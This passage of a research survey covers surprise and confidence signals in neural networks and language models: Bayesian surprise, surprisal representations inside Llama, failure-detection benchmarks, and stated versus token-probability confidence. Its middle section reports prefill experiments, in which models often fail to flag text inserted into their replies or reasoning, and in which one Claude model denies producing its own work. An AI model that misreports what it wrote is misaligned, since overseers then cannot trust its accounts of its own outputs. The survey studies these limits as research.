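The unknown coin's epistemic uncertainty before the first flip was also 0.531 bits. A decomposition of surprisal that Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) describe in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* shows why:

surprisal = Bayesian surprise + expected surprisal after updating

The last term is the outcome's surprisal under each possible bias, averaged using the updated beliefs. The equation gives 1 = 0.531 + 0.469 for heads on the first flip of the unknown coin, and 1 = 0 + 1 for the fair coin.

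Averaging each term over all possible outcomes turns this into the entropy decomposition from Section 2. Average surprisal is the total uncertainty, average Bayesian surprise is the mutual information, and the remaining term is the aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore the expected Bayesian surprise from the next observation.

On the first flip, heads and tails move the beliefs by the same amount, so the average Bayesian surprise equals the surprise for heads. After one head, tails moves the beliefs further than a second head does. A second head has a probability of 82% and a Bayesian surprise of 0.096 bits, while tails has a probability of 18% and a surprise of 0.737 bits. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.211 bits, which is the epistemic uncertainty given in Section 2 for the unknown coin after one head.

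Reading times show the difference between the two measures. In "The old man the boat", most readers first take "man" as a noun and have to reinterpret the whole sentence when they reach the second "the". Zhou and colleagues report that surprisal from language models drastically underpredicts how much readers slow down in such sentences. They built a parser that keeps a probability distribution over possible sentence structures, and found that how far each new word moved this distribution fitted the reading times better. By contrast, "The dog chased the table" ends with a much less likely word than "The dog chased the cat", but both words change the structure a reader has in mind in similar ways.

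*Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) points out that Bayesian surprise can miss rare but important anomalies, because each observation changes the beliefs less as data accumulate. Suppose someone secretly replaces a coin after hundreds of flips have established that it favors heads. An observer who has ruled out a replacement will hardly change their beliefs after the first few tails.

Some of the definitions that Modirshanechi and colleagues collected address this by measuring how strongly an outcome suggests that the world has changed. One divides the outcome's probability under the original prior by its probability under current beliefs. For tails, that is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. If there was a 1% chance that someone had just swapped in a new coin of unknown bias, a single tail raises that chance to about 5%.

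An ordinary network can supply surprisal, because this depends only on the probability it gave to the outcome. Bayesian surprise requires the whole distribution of beliefs before and after the outcome, and a network with a single setting of its weights has no distribution over weights. Researchers can instead ask a language model for its beliefs about a specific claim. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system that searches for scientific hypotheses worth testing, samples a model's beliefs about a hypothesis before and after showing it the evidence. It originally used the divergence between the two belief distributions as the search reward, but its developers found that the change in the average belief was sufficient and easier to interpret. This method measures surprise about one stated hypothesis and relies on the model's answers reflecting its beliefs.

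### Stochastic surprisal

Another approach is to measure how strongly an outcome would change a trained network's weights. Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2023), in *Stochastic Surprisal*, do this for image classifiers without needing to know the right answer:

1. Run the image through the network.
2. Pretend that the right answer is the first class, and calculate the squared error between the network's scores and that answer.
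3. Calculate the gradient of this error, which gives the direction and strength of the change that training would make to each weight in the last layer. Do not make the change.
4. Repeat for every other class and join the gradients into one long list.

The method is "stochastic" because it treats all classes as equally likely answers. It measures how surprising each answer would be, so it is available before anyone knows the outcome.

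Stochastic surprisal is a cheap relative of Bayesian surprise. Suppose a bell curve with covariance Σ describes a network's uncertainty about its weights, as in the Laplace approximation, and an outcome shifts the weights only slightly. If g is the gradient of the outcome's log-probability, the Bayesian surprise is approximately

½ gᵀ Σ g

Here g measures how strongly the outcome pushes the weights to change, and Σ measures how uncertain the weights still are. Stochastic surprisal uses a version of g but leaves out Σ, the part that depends on how much data the network has seen.

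Without Σ, the method cannot reliably tell the two coins apart. The last layer's gradient is the error in each score multiplied by the network's internal features. If the network gives both coins the same scores, it makes the same errors on both, so only a difference in the features could distinguish them. With Σ, the fair coin's Bayesian surprise is 0 however large the gradient is, because the coin's bias is already known and no outcome changes that estimate.

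Prabhushankar and AlRegib do not make this comparison, but start from the free energy principle, a neuroscience theory that the brain works to keep its surprise low. In one test of whether the gradients are useful, they trained a small second network to classify images from them. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, this raised the accuracy of a standard classifier from 67.9% to 71.4%. The gain was largest for glass blur, at 8.2 percentage points, and below 0.4 points for changes in brightness. For a classifier already trained with a strong method for resisting damage, accuracy rose only from 89.85% to 89.89%.

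They also used the gradients to judge image quality. On one set of damaged images, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.872 to 0.908. On part of a larger set, the correlation with quality scores from other algorithms fell from 0.820 to 0.800. These tests show that the gradients contain useful information about an image, but not that they measure how surprising it is.

### A record of surprise inside a language model

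*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) looks for surprise in the activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. It compares the base model, trained only to predict text, with the post-trained version, trained further to act as an assistant.

For each token the model read, researchers calculated surprisal from the probability the model had assigned to that token one step earlier. They grouped the activations at layer 21 of 80 into bins by surprisal and averaged the activations in each bin. The averages formed a curve ordered from low surprisal to high, so the activations after a token encode how unlikely that token was. The researchers found such curves in the base model reading web text and in the post-trained model reading its own replies.

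The two curves pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. To find out why, Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the post-trained model and the chat format fixed but replaced the model's replies with another model's. The representations of its own text and the other model's text were still nearly perpendicular. Random directions would be nearly perpendicular too, but these are probably not random, because the post-trained model's representations of web text mostly lined up with the base model's. The model therefore seems to represent surprise differently when it reads its own writing.

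The next experiment measured what a surprising token does to the following prediction. The researchers took a fixed text, added one of 20 possible next tokens ranging from likely to unlikely, and recorded how the entropy of the model's prediction changed. The relationship was roughly linear:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy before the token, H′ is the entropy after it, and S is the token's surprisal. The left side is the relative change in entropy, and the fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise. If a is positive, a token more surprising than expected makes the next prediction less certain. The intercept β is the relative change in entropy after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected.

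The slope a was similar for the base model reading web text and for the post-trained model both reading web text and in a chat. The intercept was near zero for web text in both models but strongly negative in the chat. The base model therefore already reacts to surprise. Post-training adds a tendency to become more certain in a chat even when nothing unexpected happens.

An ideal Bayesian observer of the unknown coin would show a similar pattern. After one head, a tail raises the entropy of the next prediction by 47%, while a second head lowers it by 27%. The first flip has an excess surprise of 0 but lowers the entropy by 32%, because the observer learns about the bias. Flips of the fair coin also have an excess surprise of 0, but they don't change the entropy. A negative intercept can therefore mean that a token that is no more surprising than expected still reduces uncertainty about what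 comes next. Asvin G. and Lindsey took their chat measurements at the end of the prompt, where the first word of a reply may reduce this uncertainty a lot, so the position could explain part of the difference.

Broader evidence also suggests that post-trained models become more certain on their own text. Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text (one nat is about 1.44 bits). When five post-trained models read one another's answers to the same 20 questions, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama did not have this advantage. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

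Surprise is a partial explanation. A model's own text contains few tokens that are unlikely for that model, and low surprise reduces entropy, which in turn makes the next token more predictable. Even the base model became steadily more certain when sampled at a low temperature, which favors likely tokens, but its entropy stayed about the same at the normal temperature.

To test whether the record of surprise causes these changes, Asvin G. and Lindsey steered the activations toward the average for each surprisal bin. Steering toward high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering toward low surprise lowered it. Steering toward the averages for different levels of entropy, across a range of 0.93 nats, changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text. So the network's record of surprise influences its uncertainty, but its readable record of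 that uncertainty has little effect on it. The comparison is not exact, because the two tests steered different layers at different strengths.

### Recognizing inserted text

If a model has an internal record of surprise, it might use that record to detect words it would not have written. Developers can test this with a prefill, which is text someone places at the start of a model's reply for the model to continue.

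Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama open questions such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The post-trained model tends to settle on one topic before it starts writing, and over 50 attempts it chose the same topic much more often than the base model did. The researchers then prefilled its reply with "Haggis is". The model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. This held for all eight topics they tried. In the base model, entropy was lower after the open question, perhaps because the prefill narrowed an otherwise open choice.

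The model can also report in words that its reply was prefilled, meaning that someone else wrote the beginning. The instructions gave a 50% chance of a prefill, and the model had to answer the question, analyze its reply and give a verdict. On five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99.

To find what the verdict depended on, the researchers changed the stored results from which attention retrieves information about the user's question. For example, they replaced the results for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis", so that the haggis prefill fit the request. These replacements lowered the probability of the verdict "prefilled" to below 0.01 in four of the five topics and to 0.16 in the other. When the model had chosen its own topic, the same kind of replacement could make it wrongly report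 that its reply was prefilled. This worked at some point in the reply for all eight topics.

The replacement worked even when it was made after the model had finished answering, just before it began its analysis. The model therefore seems to compare the question with the reply only when it has to give a verdict, rather than retrieve a warning signal it stored while reading the prefill.

To test whether the comparison used the surprise representation, Asvin G. and Lindsey split the effect of the replacement into a part in the directions that represent surprise and entropy, and a part containing everything else. Adding only the surprise and entropy part did not change the verdict, while adding only the other part reproduced the full effect. The model's report that some of its text was not its own therefore does not depend on its representation of surprise.

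### Trusting a report of surprise

A correct statement such as "I would not have written that" is not evidence that the model has read its own surprise signal, because it may have reached the same conclusion in another way, such as by judging whether the passage fits the question. The report and the signal could then disagree if a passage fits the question well but is full of unlikely wording. Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate surprisal directly instead of asking the model.

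Changing the model's internal record of the question changes its verdict, so the verdict is not a random guess either. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret this record as the model's intention to write about a certain topic. A simpler explanation may be that replacing the record of "Think of a food" with that of "Describe haggis" also changes which question the model appears to have received. A reply about pizza would then look wrong because it doesn't answer that question. An outsider reading the conversation could notice the same mismatch, so the result does not establish privileged access.

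A model's stated reasons for its verdict need separate checking. In one published transcript, Llama correctly reported a prefill and explained that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. The instructions had suggested looking for changes of style. But the replacement experiments changed the verdict without changing the reply's wording.

Tests on stronger models also show that reacting to inserted text and reporting it are different abilities. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models text that argued against their usual preferences, such as a case for blockbuster games when the model normally chose indie games. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual choice and whether, when asked, it said the text was not its own. Across models and conditions, the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08).

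When text was inserted into the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the model returned to its usual choice 48.6% of the time but identified only about 35% of the insertions. In a quarter of cases, it returned to its usual choice while attributing the inserted text to itself. It never flagged untampered text as inserted in this experiment. A more detailed prompt raised detection to as much as 95%, so a low detection rate may partly reflect how the question was asked.

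Some of the detection relied on superficial clues. In one test, software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and removing the tags changed how often models identified the text as foreign. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 denied producing most of its own successful programming work. When the models only had to continue a conversation, they almost never mentioned that someone had replaced an earlier reply. Wang and colleagues observed only behavior, so their results don't show whether surprise plays any part inside these models.

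The internal evidence is narrow. Asvin G. and Lindsey ran the steering and replacement experiments with short, simple prompts on Llama 3.1 70B, which is far behind the strongest models of late 2026. They did not test agents that alternate between writing their own text and reading large amounts of material from tools and documents. They also do not know how the record of surprise changes the next prediction.

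The negative result applies to the directions found by averaging activations. Other parts of the network could represent surprise in a form that this method misses. The record also concerns recent tokens, while the verdict comes at the end of a full reply, when the surprise of the opening words may have faded.

Most importantly, the model was asked who wrote the text, but never how surprising it was. A more direct test would be to ask the model to rate how unexpected each passage is and compare its ratings with the actual surprisal. Researchers could then steer the surprise representation to see whether the ratings change accordingly.

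## How well do these signals track actual errors?

A fair comparison tests every confidence signal on the same questions and, where possible, the same answers. Otherwise a signal can score well just because its model makes mistakes that are easy to spot. Calibration and discrimination also need separate scores, because a signal can do well on one and badly on the other, as with the two models in Section 1.

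### Image classifiers

The error predictors in Section 3 did well in tests by their inventors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) made a broader comparison. It tested ConfidNet, DeVries and Taylor's hint method, and DeepGamblers against the plain softmax score and several uses of Monte Carlo dropout. DeepGamblers trains a classifier to bet on its answers or hold back part of its stake. The tests covered six image datasets, including versions with damaged images, new varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes.

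To compute their main score, they reject every answer below a confidence threshold, measure the error rate among the remaining answers, and average these rates over all thresholds. Lower scores are better, and a method can lower its score by making the classifier more accurate or by better ranking its answers by confidence. The table shows results for a standard convolutional network.

| Confidence score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, damaged | Wildlife photos | Wildlife, new cameras | Tissue images | Tissue, new hospital |
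|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, one run | 0.56% | 9.3% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 14.3% |
| Softmax, averaged over dropout runs | 0.52% | 8.1% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 15.1% |
| Mutual information from dropout | 0.57% | 8.8% | 5.4% | 7.1% | 0.7% | 16.4% |
| ConfidNet | 0.53% | 8.9% | 14.3% | 14.4% | 0.5% | 13.2% |
| Hint method | 0.52% | 9.8% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 3.4% | 28.2% |
| DeepGamblers | 0.54% | 8.9% | 10.1% | 8.9% | 0.4% | 21.8% |

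No method beat the softmax scores across the whole range of tests. ConfidNet did better than softmax on tissue images but had more than twice the error on wildlife photos. On CIFAR-10 and tissue images, the shift in the data affected the results far more than the choice of score did. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did best when the new classes were unrelated to the original task, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, but they lost this advantage on subtler changes.

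Mutual information, which measures the epistemic part of the uncertainty, was never better than the averaged softmax score in these columns. In theory, it should have done especially well on new classes, where epistemic uncertainty is greatest. Jaeger and colleagues found no such pattern and concluded that their results gave no clear way to tell epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty apart.

The benchmark also explains why its results seem to contradict ConfidNet's original ones. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet did have a higher AUROC than the averaged softmax score. But training with dropout made the classifier more accurate, and making fewer mistakes outweighed detecting them slightly less well.

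Some methods may have outperformed the softmax score in published comparisons because of rounding. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high probabilities to exactly 1, so those answers can't be ranked against each other. For a large pretrained classifier on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the softmax score's AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949.

Jaeger and colleagues did not test deep ensembles, so their results don't show whether ensembles would have beaten softmax. They measured calibration separately, after rescaling the scores that are not probabilities, and found that several alternatives were about as well calibrated as softmax.

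### A different score, a different ranking

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) addresses a flaw in the benchmark's main score. If the most confident answer is wrong, the error rate at the strictest threshold is 100%, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. On CIFAR-10, a dropout method did better than DeepGamblers on this score, although DeepGamblers was more accurate and ranked its answers better. The images behind the most confident mistakes were ambiguous or wrongly labeled.

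Traub and colleagues instead count accepted mistakes as a share of all inputs, including the rejected ones, and average that share over all thresholds. With accuracy a, the result is

(1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Lower values are better. In Section 1's example, where both models are right 70% of the time, Model A gets 0.15 and Model B gets 0.045, although their Brier scores are nearly equal.

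Rescoring the benchmark changed which methods ranked in the top three on five of the six datasets. Averaging over dropout runs improved the softmax score in most settings, but no method beat softmax in all of them. The main conclusion therefore held, though the ranking of methods depended heavily on the measure used.

The benchmark *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found that no advanced score consistently outperformed softmax, and warned that good calibration is not a reliable sign that a score will detect errors. The top softmax probability remains the standard baseline in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026).

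Bayesian methods have a stronger record on calibration than on detecting unfamiliar inputs. *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2019) compared three image classifiers with two Bayesian versions of each. One version used dropout, and the other fitted a bell curve to the weights that training passed through. On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, the Bayesian version had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the original in 9 of 12 comparisons. The largest reduction from dropout was from 6.8 to 4.2 percentage points, but for one network the bell-curve version raised the error from 3.1 to 4.9.

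Mitros and Mac Namee also trained the networks on five of the ten classes and measured how much their uncertainty differed between images from those classes and images from the other five. The Bayesian version showed a larger difference in only 5 of 12 comparisons. They conclude that the results tend to favor the Bayesian methods overall, but this count does not support that conclusion for unfamiliar classes.

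### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Kumaran compared confidence signals from language models on the same answers, using a two-stage design borrowed from animal experiments. In the first stage, the model answers a question from a prompt that doesn't mention abstaining. A separate prompt then shows it the answer and asks for a rating, using the ten phrases described in Section 1. In the second stage, the model sees its answer again and either commits to giving it to a user or abstains. Kumaran could therefore test whether each signal predicts that the answer is right and whether it predicts that the model will commit to it.

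The study covers eight models, counting Qwen 3 235B twice because it ran both with and without written reasoning. The table shows the four that ran without reasoning. In this study, SimpleQA's short factual questions have four options each, while the MMLU-Pro questions have ten and are limited to science and mathematics. "Stated" is the confidence rating the model gives in words, and "log-prob." is the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. ECE is in percentage points.

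| Model and questions | ECE, stated | ECE, log-prob. | AUROC for being right, stated | AUROC for being right, log-prob. | AUROC for abstaining, stated | AUROC for abstaining, log-prob. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 24.6 | 4.1 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 35.1 | 2.6 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 24.4 | 1.9 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
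| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 26.8 | 5.5 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 8.7 | 5.8 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 31.6 | 7.1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 40.8 | 4.6 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 6.4 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Log-probability confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence in every row, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65. Its lead in calibration appears larger, but that comparison is uneven because Kumaran used separate marked answers to choose a temperature for the probabilities and left the stated ratings unadjusted. The temperatures ranged from 3.4 to 7.8, so the raw probabilities must also have been far too high.

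Asking for a confidence score from 0 to 100 did not solve the problem. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.50, which is chance, and 0.68. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 gave a score of 100 in more than 98% of its valid replies, so its scores barely distinguished one answer from another.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

Stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness in all eight rows, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.13. For log-probability confidence, the median difference was only 0.02. The same pattern held with a more neutral prompt, although removing the advice to be cautious cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%.

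This difference alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures anything other than correctness. Suppose a model predicts equal numbers of flips from two kinds of coin. Its confidence is 50% for fair coins and 82% for unknown coins that have landed heads once, and it abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%. Its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC for predicting correctness is only 0.68 because many of the flips are down to chance. The difference is 0.32, even though the confidence is an accurate estimate of the chance of being right.

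Kumaran tested this rival explanation by removing the part of stated confidence that a straight-line fit to log-probability confidence could predict. If stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict nothing. The remainder predicted abstention in all eight rows, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, about chance. In the reverse test, the remainder of log-probability confidence still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

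One weakness of the test is that if the same random error affects both the rating and the later decision, the remainder will predict abstention even without a separate signal for commitment. Either way, part of the model's stated confidence is related to its decision but not to whether its answer is right. Stated confidence is a better guide to whether the model will stand by its answer than to whether the answer is right.

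Activations also predict the decision to abstain better than they predict correctness. Just after Gemma 4's answer, before any mention of abstaining, a probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94 and whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore appears once the model has its answer.

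### Reasoning models

Stated confidence compares more favorably with token probabilities in models that write out their reasoning. The table gives the AUROC for predicting correct answers in the two reasoning models whose token probabilities were available. SuperGPQA contains graduate-level questions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions that models answer in their own words.

| Questions | Gemini 3 Flash, stated | Gemini 3 Flash, log-prob. | Qwen 3 235B, stated | Qwen 3 235B, log-prob. |
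|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| SuperGPQA, hard | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.62 | 0.55 | not available | not available |

Stated confidence was better in four of the seven comparisons, including all three on the two hardest sets. A reasoning model has often settled on an answer before it writes the final token, so that token's probability carries little information about earlier uncertainty. Kumaran tried to avoid this problem on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro by cutting off the reasoning at 95% of its length and asking the model for its current answer.

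Stated confidence was still linked to whether a model committed to an answer. Across four reasoning models and four sets of questions, it predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median difference of 0.16.

### What a trained estimate learns

Training can greatly improve a confidence estimate, but the improvement may not carry over to new subjects. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions on general science, medicine and arithmetic. Some topics appeared only in the test questions.

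For each question, accuracy is the probability the model gives to the right option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favor:

consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options)

Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. A confidence estimate that follows consistency will therefore be high on the kind of mistake users most need to know about.

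Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first is based on stated confidence and the second on a probe on adapted versions of the models. Like AUROC, correlation doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low overall.

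For Qwen3.5-9B, the trained estimate tracked accuracy more closely than consistency on arithmetic (correlations of 0.99 and 0.84), but tracked consistency more closely on medical questions (0.94, against 0.81 for accuracy). The medical estimates were far too high on many questions where the model consistently picked a wrong option. They also never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, although accuracy often did.

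Yax and colleagues attribute the reversal to how closely the test questions resemble the training questions. The arithmetic topics were all similar, while the test topics in medicine and science were new subjects, such as ophthalmology. Two other results support this explanation. When models were trained on arithmetic, their estimates tracked accuracy on new arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, the estimates also moved away from accuracy and toward consistency as the distance from the nearest training questions increased (r = 0.49).

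Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training. It mostly remained when the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, while accuracy tracking largely disappeared. They suggest that tracking consistency is a form of self-knowledge that works on any question, whereas tracking accuracy is more like an outsider's knowledge of where the model tends to fail.

This helps explain the P(IK) results in Section 4. An estimator trained on marked answers can learn that a model is bad at certain topics, but only for topics like those in its training data. On other topics, it may rely on how settled the model's answer is. The evidence comes from fairly small models that answered without reasoning, so it is unclear whether larger reasoning models have the same limit.

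### Do ensembles share the blind spot?

Yax and colleagues did not test methods that vary the weights, but a simple calculation shows when those methods would help. Suppose five networks choose between answers A and B, and B is correct. If all five give A a probability of 97%, their average is also 97% and their mutual information is zero, so the ensemble is as confidently wrong as any single network. If three give 97% to A and two give 97% to B, the average probability of A falls to about 59% and the mutual information is high.

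An ensemble can therefore detect mistakes that some of its networks make consistently and others don't, which repeated answers from a single network would not reveal. But it misses mistakes that all its networks make, as in Johnson and colleagues' experiment in Section 6. These could include misconceptions that are common in the training data.

Bayesian adapters may be more prone to this problem than ensembles of separately trained models. All the sampled versions share the same frozen original weights, and the adapter adds only a small change to them, so a false claim that the original model learned firmly could remain in every version. Separately trained models differ more from each other, but the results in Section 8 suggest that they also often fail on the same questions.

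### Hedging words

Many users see only phrases such as "probably" or "I'm fairly certain", never a percentage. One way to test these phrases is to check how often a model is right when it uses each one, regardless of the phrase's ordinary meaning. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) did this for seven models on seven sets of questions. The researchers measured each model's accuracy when it used a given phrase on training questions, then took that accuracy as the model's confidence when it used the same phrase on test questions.

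Averaged over the models, the phrases had a calibration error of 8.2 percentage points when the test questions came from the same set and 17.7 when they came from a different one. The percentages that the models stated directly had an error of 16.6. The phrases have an advantage here, because the researchers set the phrases' values using marked answers but took the percentages at face value. Even so, GPT-4o's percentages had a lower error (7.6) than its phrases did on the same set (8.6).

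The phrases transferred poorly because their accuracy mostly varied with question difficulty. Their ranking by accuracy also changed between question sets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21. Phrases that reliably signaled a wrong answer were rare. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and question set had a phrase with an accuracy below 10%.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model's uncertainty phrases reflect how consistently it answers. They sampled more responses to each question and measured the share that did not contradict the original statement. Across 13 models and 11 datasets, using a phrase's average share to predict the share on new questions gave an error of about 0.12 within the same dataset and about 0.20 on other datasets. The error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5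 and from 0.08 to 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Most models' phrases ranked fairly consistently across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan excluded statements without a hedge, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Whether a model hedges at all is therefore much more informative than whether it uses "perhaps" or "likely".

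This test compares how confident a model sounds with how consistent its answers are, so a model could state a mistake confidently and still score perfectly if it makes that mistake every time.

### Other languages

Readers also interpret the same phrase differently. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had native speakers of seven languages rate how confident an AI seemed in 560 hedged statements. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ratings than most others to statements meant to express very low certainty, and Japanese speakers gave lower ratings to statements meant to express high certainty. The researchers used the ratings to give each phrase a probability distribution instead of a single number.

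They then tested 23 versions of open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on the same 1,000 questions in each language. On multiple-choice questions, the option probabilities had the best calibration, followed by agreement among ten samples, hedging phrases and finally stated percentages. The probabilities were also best at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some models stated less than 25% confidence in their answer to a four-option question, although a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

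Average calibration was best in English, and significantly better than in every other language except French. The link between language and calibration remained after the researchers accounted for differences in accuracy. Discrimination was also significantly better in English than in French, Italian, Japanese and Chinese, but the differences from German and Hindi were not significant. A calibration figure measured in English is therefore likely to be too optimistic for many users.

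When the models answered in their own words, hedging phrases overtook token probabilities in calibration, with an ECE of 49.0 percentage points compared with 53.7, though both scores are very poor. Token probabilities did worse partly because, in free text, their average also reflects how predictable the wording is.

Instruction tuning generally made token probabilities and agreement between samples better at identifying errors but worse calibrated. It improved the calibration of stated percentages and hedging phrases.

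### Comparisons on the same model

These studies do not show whether a Bayesian method or stated confidence better predicts a given language model's errors. The adapter results in Section 2 do not include stated confidence, and Kumaran and Terranova and colleagues did not test Bayesian adapters or ensembles. Comparing figures across the studies would be misleading because the models, questions and answer formats all differ.

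In a direct test, the original model's stated confidence and a Bayesian adapter's uncertainty would also be judged on different sets of mistakes, because the adapter changes some of the model's answers and averaging over its samples changes more. Jaeger and colleagues identified this problem in image classifiers. To deal with it, researchers could fix the answers in advance and have each method rate them, or let the answers differ and use a score that counts accuracy as well as ranking, such as the one by Traub and colleagues.

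Comparisons with the strongest commercial models are harder still, because outsiders cannot sample their weights and often cannot see their token probabilities. Developers could run the tests themselves but, as Section 1 noted, they seldom publish calibration results. Liu and Cohan's results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are among the few outside measurements cited here for models near the frontier, and they concern consistency rather than correctness.
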